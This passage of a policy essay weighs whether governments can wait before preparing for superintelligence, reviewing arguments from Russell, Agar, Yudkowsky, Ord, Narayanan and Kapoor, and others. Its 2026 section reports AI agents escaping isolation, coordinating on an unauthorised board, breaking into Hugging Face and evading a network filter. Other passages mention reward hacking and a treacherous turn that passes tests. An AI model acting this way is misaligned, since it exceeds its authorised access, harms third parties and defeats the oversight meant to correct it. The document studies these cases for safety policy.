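President Obama gave a looser version of the same answer in an interview with *Wired* that year. MIRI quotes him as saying that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks for general intelligence. If general intelligence was three or five decades away, he said, our children or grandchildren would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". In excerpts that the Future of Humanity Institute published, he says he told his national security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world. He was more concerned that hostile people would use AI to break into computer systems. Joi Ito of MIT, who was interviewed with him, thought that general AI would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for.

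Bill Hibbard, who had called for democratic control of AI in a 2002 book, thought the officials had misjudged the stakes. *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016) criticizes the officials for mentioning a comparison between AI and mobile computing, when they should have compared it to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard thought this led them to ask for too little openness. They wanted transparency about how federally funded state and local AI systems make decisions, whereas he wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He granted that this could help criminals, so he also wanted the government to search for powerful AI systems as it searches for nuclear and biological weapons.

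Hibbard's proposal is a good test of the claim that policy should be almost the same either way. A government that plans to detect superintelligence before it arrives must know what is happening inside the companies that might build it. It would be unlikely to demand such access if it thought AI was comparable to the smartphone.

### Mars and the asteroid

The best-known remark in favour of waiting came from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese internet company Baidu, who said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. According to *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blog post that quotes him at more length, he acknowledged that there might be killer robots in the far future.

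Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replied that the right time to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He instead compared AI research to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

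The asteroid comparison makes his case look a little too easy, because astronomers could tell engineers the asteroid's size, path and arrival date, and nobody can do that for superintelligence. A closer comparison would be a faint object that may be heading for Earth. People would probably build better telescopes before a rocket, but they would start on the telescopes at once.

Russell's argument does not depend on superintelligence being close. Robin Hanson quotes Russell's timeline of about eighty years in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, and reads Russell as asking only that a few people look into the problem.

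The argument depends on how long preparation takes and how much warning there will be. Suppose preparation takes 10 years and a clear warning comes 20, 10 or 3 years before superintelligence.

| Length of warning | Probability | If preparation takes 10 years | If it takes 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% | In time | In time |
| 10 years | 30% | Just in time | Too late |
| 3 years | 20% | Too late | Too late |

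A government that waits for the warning fails to prepare in time in 20% of cases, even though the average warning of 13.6 years is long enough. A ten-year warning leaves just enough time. If preparation takes eleven years, or if ministers spend a year arguing about whether the warning is real, waiting fails in half of cases.

How much an early start helps depends on how much of the work people can do before the warning. If they can do seven of the ten years' work in advance, they can finish the rest even with the shortest warning, three years. If they can do only two, the remaining eight years' work will take too long for a three-year warning, but they will have two years to spare with a ten-year one.

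### Expecting a solution

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks progress in AI will itself show us how to control it. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, distinguishes unsolved problems that we can rationally expect to solve from those we cannot. In 2015 the best electric car could go 435 kilometres on one charge. City planners could reasonably assume that somebody would build one that could go 600, even if nobody yet knew how. But it would be odd to build a cage for a live Tyrannosaurus on the assumption that time travel will soon deliver one. Agar thinks controlling a superintelligence is a problem of the first kind.

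Agar argues that machines are learning to act in the world much more slowly than they are learning to calculate. IBM's Watson could identify Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. The first machines to pursue goals of their own will therefore be clumsy, and people will notice if their goals are bad. For example, people would soon notice if a program for studying cancer began advising them to smoke. Programmers could then correct it, and continue correcting its successors as they became more skilful. Agar also expects there to be many AI systems, which will keep each other in check. He concludes that delaying AI would only delay the solution.

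Agar meant this as an argument against stopping AI research, and it is a reasonable one, but it is a poor argument for ignoring superintelligence. Agar himself says it is good that some people are concerned. We can expect better batteries because thousands of engineers are working on them. If Agar's argument persuaded them all to stop, the range of electric cars would stay at 435 kilometres. Batteries also have no deadline. If a better one comes ten years late, drivers have to recharge more often in the meantime, but a way to control superintelligence is of little use if it comes ten years after superintelligence does.

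Agar also imagined programmers rewriting the faulty lines of code. A modern neural network has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Developers have to retrain it and then test whether the fault is gone. A system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass those tests even if the fault remained.

### Would people recognise the warning?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. He starts with an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students completed a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students,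 nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough.

If three students each had a 75% chance of reacting and ignored one another, all three would sit still only about 1.6% of the time. In the experiment, all three sat still in 62.5% of the groups. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of nothing, so each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees that they look calm too.

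Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is worse evidence of fire than smoke under a door. When the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He predicts that AGI will have no equivalent alarm, because people will be able to dispute any sign short of AGI itself. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, for instance, one could say either that machines were becoming more general or that Go was easier than people had thought.

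He adds that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first such reaction.

The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw atomic energy. In 1933 he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and it annoyed him. Soon afterwards he thought of the chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. He patented the idea and then had the British Admiralty keep the patent secret because he feared what it could be used for, so the public could not read the best warning of the atomic age. But Szilard did not yet know which element would work, and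 nobody discovered that uranium atoms could split until the end of 1938. A government that had believed him in 1933 would not have known what to build or what to guard.

These stories are about technologies that arrived sooner than expected, and one could tell others about technologies that have long seemed fifty years away and still do. Yudkowsky accepts this. He argues that people say "fifty years" in both cases, because not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before.

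A reader of the essay showed that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, the expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if superintelligence had a 5% chance of arriving each year, an ideal forecaster would say "twenty years on average" every year until it came. Someone who heard this and immediately began ten years of preparation would still have a 40% chance of being too late.

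Yudkowsky also describes a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and another suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Systems were then scoring 50% or 60%, and a few months later one reached about 70%. That was still below 80%, but the panel's silence suggests that they had no detailed picture of the next two years, let alone the next fifty.

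The best reply is *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), which points out that people took great care over the ozone layer, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons, though there was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about any of them. Evidence and respectable support can build up gradually. People can also try to create a fire alarm, for example by agreeing in advance on what would count as one. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the related point that we obey fire alarms partly because schools have drilled us to.

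One of Yudkowsky's predictions also looks too gloomy now. He wrote that leading scientists would believe in AGI once machines seemed smart in conversation, by which time AGI would already be here. Chatbots seemed smart to millions of people from late 2022, but few experts thought they were AGI. So the public got a vivid sign in advance, and worrying about AI became much more respectable. As he expected, though, people disagreed about what the sign meant.

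### What is worth doing early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. When the first cars appeared, a government could easily have planned its cities differently, but it had no reason to.

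The dilemma supports both sides. Those who want to wait can argue that we still know too little to choose good rules, and those who want to act can argue that rules will soon be very hard to impose. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. That favors a reporting requirement, which a government can repeal, over building a superintelligence, which might prevent anyone from shutting it down.

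In 2015, Scott Alexander set out a five-step case for taking AI risk seriously on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was more than 95% confident that machines would eventually far surpass us and that our existence would then depend on their goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that it should start at once. Several readers thought research should wait because too little was known. They said that if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards so that German spies could not read them.

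Alexander replied that the early work was meant to find out what kind of problem people faced, not to produce code for the machines of 2075, and that it had already had some success. One example is wireheading. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain may press the button that activates them thousands of times an hour and lose interest in everything else. Alexander recalled a program that similarly changed its own score to an absurdly high number instead of doing its task. Any system that learns from rewards may do this, so researchers could study the problem without knowing how future systems would work.

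History supports Alexander more than the readers' example suggests. In 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote a secret report on the theory of cryptography, in which he proved that one kind of cipher is unbreakable. He published a version of it in 1949, and cryptographers still rely on his mathematics, although advice about punch cards has gone out of date. Researchers also had more to study in 2016 than the sceptics supposed. In its reply to the White House, Bostrom's institute listed four research topics it considered "shovel ready", including how to stop a machine from resisting when people interrupt it.

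Alexander gave several reasons not to leave preparation to later generations. Tests on weaker machines may mislead them. Brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years without gaining protection from heroin, because no animal was clever enough to make it. Progress from human-level AI to superintelligence might also be too fast for trial and error. And some problems take a long time to solve. Philosophers have argued about Pascal's wager for about 345 years without finding a general solution, while the median expert at the time expected human-level AI in 25 years.

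The philosopher Toby Ord asks what work to start with, which is a more useful question than whether to start now. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he observes that we are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that engineers have switched to another kind, or that they would have solved the problem anyway. But some work is worth more the earlier people do it.

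| Kind of work | Better early or late? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research on one specific danger | Mostly late | People will know more about the danger and have better tools |
| Finding out which problems matter most | Early | It saves years of work in the wrong direction |
| Training people and improving organisations | Early | There is more time to use the skills |
| Raising money and recruiting people | Early | Recruits can bring in more recruits |
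| Research in which each step needs the one before | Fairly early | Extra people cannot do the steps all at once |

Ord thinks it plausible that specific research is less than a tenth as valuable now as it would be later, while work that recruits people or corrects the general direction could be ten times as valuable now. He is least sure about research that has to be done in steps, since examples from business suggest a head start of only a couple of years. He makes an exception for some early technical work because it can show whether a danger is real and win other scientists' respect.

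These figures would change the plans of Anna, the donor whose $10 million would save 240 lives if she spent it on specific research now. She was inclined to wait until 2050 because she assumed the research would be a hundred times as productive by then. If it is only ten times as productive, waiting saves 2,000 lives, the same as giving to her health charity. But if training and recruiting researchers now is worth ten times as much as specific research now, spending the money on that saves 2,400. The figures are far too rough for her to rely on the difference between 2,000 and 2,400, but they show that some kinds of work may be worth funding now even if it is too early for others.

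Ord wrote this in 2014, when he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He recommended about a decade of mainly general preparation, followed by more research on specific risks. That decade is over, so even on his fairly patient schedule, it is now time for more research on specific risks.

### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 are a partial test of Obama's prediction. AI companies publicly lost control of some of their systems. None of these systems was superintelligent, but the incidents are the kind of warning that people who want to wait are counting on.

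In July, many OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. A week after the attack ended, and four days after Hugging Face had announced it, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April.

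In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. After another OpenAI agent got past a network filter on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. The heads of both companies also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

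Some of the people who build these systems have also warned about them. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to speak publicly about risks. In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone.

Governments acted last. On 25 September, the United States announced it would hold a dialogue with China on superintelligence and open a channel for discussing AI incidents. Four days later, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. As of 7 October, the accord has no legal force, the next exchange with China is due by November, and OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident in its new safeguards.

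One can read this as a success for waiting. The agents were clumsy enough for people to catch them, as Agar predicted. Companies that compete fiercely admitted embarrassing failures, let outsiders investigate and gave up valuable time. Less than eleven weeks passed between Hugging Face's announcement and the White House accord, which is fast for governments. None of this required everybody to agree that AGI was near, so Grace seems right that people can act without a fire alarm.

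But the response was also arguably late and voluntary. The victim noticed the July attack before the company whose agents carried it out, so nobody was ready to shut the agents down. OpenAI began releasing a more capable model in early September, less than three weeks before the next incident. The companies can end their pauses whenever they like. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, because it did not want to pause without a significant lead over its competitors. President Trump, who signed the accord, also said that the United States would not slow down. By then the industry had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, which is the position Collingridge warned about.

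Hundreds of the agents cooperated, which also counts against Agar's hope that AI systems would restrain one another. However, these agents all came from one company, and he had imagined a more varied community. Their behaviour casts doubt, too, on the idea that early warning gives enough time to solve a problem. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That is close to the problem with rewards that Alexander described in 2015, which was still unsolved eleven years later.

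The second reading fits the facts about governments better, since nobody outside the companies gained any power to stop them. The companies, however, responded to the warnings within weeks, partly because of earlier preparation. METR had spent years learning how to test AI agents before OpenAI needed an investigation, and both companies had already written rules about dangerous capabilities. This was mostly the general kind of preparation that Ord recommended doing early.

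It is still unclear how much time the warning gives, because the incidents of 2026 are compatible with both early and late forecasts for AGI. If the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right that AGI will come in 2050, people have about 24 years, and ten years of preparation could start well after 2030. If the earliest median date from the *AI 2027* team is right, they have about four years.

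## What does it cost to take superintelligence seriously too early?

If superintelligence is still a century away, people who prepare for it now are acting on a false alarm. Talk of extinction may distract them from harms that AI already causes. The money they spend could do more good elsewhere, and their precautions may do damage. People who think other issues deserve this attention more base their argument on at least one of these concerns.

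### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers signed it. Three researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and one at Google objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas et al.). They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people tend to look where others are looking. If extinction became a top priority, they think, mass surveillance, biased decision systems and the effects of AI on workers would get less attention.

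They regard extinction by a superintelligent AI as possible but very unlikely. AI depends on people for electricity and chips, and would continue to until machines did all the mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making. People would see that change coming and could intervene.

Richards and colleagues also claim that making extinction a priority may get in the way of dealing with known harms, but that dealing with known harms doesn't hinder efforts to prevent extinction. For example, a rule against releasing AI models openly might help to contain a dangerous system, but it could also protect monopolies and make models harder to inspect. Teaching people to resist scammers who use AI, on the other hand, might also help them resist a manipulative superintelligence. But if attention is finite, work on biased hiring software takes time away from work on controlling superintelligence. Swoboda,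 Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that removing biased text from training data might not reduce existential risk.

Richards and colleagues compare superintelligence to an asteroid strike, which humanity spends relatively little on because it is improbable. That spending still paid for a NASA mission that changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. The comparison therefore supports a modest effort on superintelligence. This is roughly what Richards and colleagues want, since they say research on existential risk should continue and object only to making it a global priority.

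### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in tone.

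Across the studies, participants rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in study 1 or 2 | Change in study 3 |
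|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because that many tests at the 5% level would produce three or four positive results by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, the drop just missed statistical significance, and they did not replicate it in their third and largest study. Their p-value for that study implies that a drop of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely.

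The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants could give every risk nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

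Swoboda and colleagues looked for distraction in institutions. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and funders kept supporting organisations that work on it. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. (One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023.)

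This evidence is incomplete because ChatGPT increased interest in every AI topic. Present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had been talking about extinction, and counts of bills or searches cannot rule that out.

Some campaigners worry about the opposite, that warnings of extinction barely move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to distract the public much, though they might still distract ministers and funders.

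### What else the effort could achieve

Working on superintelligence has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. Even if nobody forgets about bias or surveillance, money spent on superintelligence can't be spent on malaria. Vinding raises this objection in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to an essay by Lukas Gloor, who had argued that altruists can expect to do the most good by focusing on AI. Vinding, who wants to reduce suffering, argues that nobody should be very confident of having found the best cause. There may be serious risks that nobody has thought of yet, so he would put more effort into working out what to prioritise.

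He also thinks much of the talk about superintelligence confuses two meanings of "intelligence": cognitive ability, and the general ability to achieve goals, which also depends on tools and energy. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would produce no more electricity. Cleverer people could improve the machines, but most already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency could double only a couple of times. Vinding adds that computers have improved exponentially for decades while economic growth has stayed fairly stable or slowed slightly.

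This is a good reason to doubt that smarter machines would transform the whole economy overnight, but a weaker reason to think they would be harmless, because a machine can break into computers or deceive people without a better engine.

Vinding's point about opportunity cost counts against making AI the top priority, but not against giving it some attention. Suppose a ministry has ten analysts studying national threats. The first one it assigns to superintelligence does work worth 10 points, because nobody there has looked at the subject before. The second adds 5 points, the third 2.5, and so on. An analyst who studies pandemics always adds 4. The ministry should then assign two analysts to superintelligence and eight to pandemics. To justify assigning nobody to superintelligence, a critic would have to show that even the first analyst would do more good elsewhere. Vinding doesn't try to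 show this, and he agrees that it is worth preparing for outcomes with high stakes.

Individuals can specialise more than a ministry can. The donor Anna can reasonably give everything to a health charity, and a cancer researcher may never need to think about superintelligence, as long as others do. But Bostrom's default view is about what "we" can ignore, and a society is not ignoring superintelligence if a few hundred of its people study it.

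### When the precautions do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about what governments might do than about wasted effort. In the last part of *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that some defences against superintelligence would make the world more dangerous if AI turns out to be a normal technology that spreads over decades, as they expect. They mainly mean nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI. A government might require a licence to build large models, restrict chip exports, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

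They doubt that this would work for long, because many people know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also think it would create new risks. A few companies would face less competition and gain more power. Safety research needs deep access to the best models, and only those companies' own researchers would have it. Hospitals, banks and power companies might all come to depend on one model, so a single flaw would expose them all. In the 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) exploited a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows.

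A simple calculation shows why the dilemma is hard to escape. Suppose every AI model has a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year, independently of the others. If everyone relies on one model, there is a 5% chance that everyone is harmed. If people divide themselves evenly among ten models, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails, but each failure harms only a tenth of them. The average harm is the same, and it is almost impossible for everyone to be harmed at once. But if a single failure could kill everyone, ten models would be eight times as dangerous as one.

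Narayanan and Kapoor also object to nonproliferation on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build a model limits freedom in a way that funding research on defences does not.

The principle is attractive, but it depends on who counts as reasonable. It can't give every sceptic a veto, because then a few stubborn drivers could abolish speed limits. It also leaves out the people who bear the risk. Someone who lives next to a chemical plant, for example, can reasonably reject the owner's belief that it is safe.

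In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who shares their view of AI's slow effect on jobs but thinks its dangers call for extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists three features of extraordinary interventions:

- They restrict people because of harms that someone anticipates, not harms that have already happened.
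- They burden people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- They bypass the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out every restriction, and they call export controls on chips a modest one. But they point out that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. That was with the advantage that bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep powerful AI scarce, governments would therefore need more and more control over what people may publish. The US government once tried to restrict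 encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

This is a strong case against rationing AI to keep it from criminals. It applies less well to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face two months later. That harm was real, and OpenAI was directly responsible for the agents it ran. If a legislature used its ordinary process to pass rules for testing such agents, those rules would not be extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria.

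### The climber who is bound to fall

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, suggest a stranger way for precautions to do harm. Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to help her climb higher. The chalk would only make her fall from a greater height, so it is better to refuse. They argue that safety work on AI is like the chalk if four premises hold:

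1. AI is certain to fail badly at some point. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without safety work, AI would soon kill 10,000 people and everyone would then abandon it. With safety work, there is a 90% chance that it never fails and a 10% chance that it fails later and kills a million. Safety work then raises the expected death toll from 10,000 to 100,000. If only deaths count, it would have to cut the chance of the later failure below 1% to be worthwhile.

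The weak point is the assumption that people would abandon AI after the early failure. The attack on Hugging Face did not stop OpenAI from releasing a more capable model. Cappelen and colleagues would reply that the same reasoning applies if the climber tries again. But she would start again from the ground, whereas AI developers keep nearly everything they have learned, so refusing them safety measures would not keep later failures small.

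Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and do not apply it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments. The argument doesn't support ignoring superintelligence either. It starts from the assumption that AI threatens humanity's existence, and they mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as one possible consequence.

### Between ignoring and drastic action

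Many precautions don't restrict anyone's access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand shocks and limit the damage. They divide resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strengthening society | Protecting the free press, democracy and fair labour markets | Still helps |
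| 2. Building knowledge and skills | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| 3. Direct safeguards | Early warning systems, reports of accidents, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| 4. Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | May make it harder to control |

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers could cover both a nurse who reports that a hospital's AI misreads scans and an engineer who reports that a new model is hiding its abilities.

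Even a no-regret policy uses resources that could go elsewhere. An expert whom the government hires to study AI can't also inspect the water supply, so someone still has to compare the benefits of the two jobs.

The fourth group is an exception to the White House's 2016 claim that policy should be almost the same either way. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures too, but cautiously, and being ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect. Changing course may be impossible with open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

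Governments have done little even about the measures that both sides support. In the later Knight Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that this is because resilience requires many agencies and legislators to work together, which the US federal government does badly. A president can restrict a few AI companies with much less help. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that neglect resilience may need extraordinary measures later, which would be more burdensome and less effective.

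### Institutions that take years to build

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a strategy that fits this warning. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did.
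- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology so important to national security will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

They don't argue for the first assumption, so their essay won't persuade anyone who thinks such AI is at least a generation away. For those who accept it, the need for years of preparation is a strong reason not to wait. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and design flexible laws. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it may act too late, or panic and regulate so clumsily that it hurts companies without protecting anyone. People who fear harsh regulation therefore also have a reason to want some preparation.

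Many of the measures would take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Winter and Bullock also want regulators to be able to update legal definitions. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on.

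The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on it. They say that even a 5% chance of a positive effect would justify this spending a thousand times over. That doesn't follow, because the effect might be tiny. With a 3% risk of extinction and each life valued at $1 million, a 5% chance of removing a billionth of the risk is worth only $12,000. Political capital is also limited, as Richards and colleagues would point out. A parliament that passes one technology law a year may have to choose between protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and regulating facial recognition. But cheap measures such as the reporting rule can be worthwhile without an unlimited budget.

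### Does someone who accepts these measures still hold the default view?

One way to tell whether someone is ignoring superintelligence is to ask what they would change if they learned it was impossible. Someone who wants to protect whistleblowers only because of faulty medical software would change nothing. They are still ignoring superintelligence, even though the policy happens to help with it, just as someone who buys a house on a hill for the view is not preparing for a flood.

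Winter and Bullock say their policies would be mostly redundant if it became clear that transformative AI was not coming. Narayanan and Kapoor are much closer to the default view, because they chose most of their measures to be useful either way. But if superintelligence were impossible, they would have less reason to be cautious about open models or to be ready to change course. So the prospect affects their advice a little, even though they think the idea is confused.

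An early warning system is a harder case, because its designers have to decide what it should monitor. They can ignore superintelligence if the system monitors only cyberattacks and biological weapons. But if it also tracks how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves, to find out whether an intelligence explosion is starting, the designers have already given up the view that superintelligence can be ignored for now.
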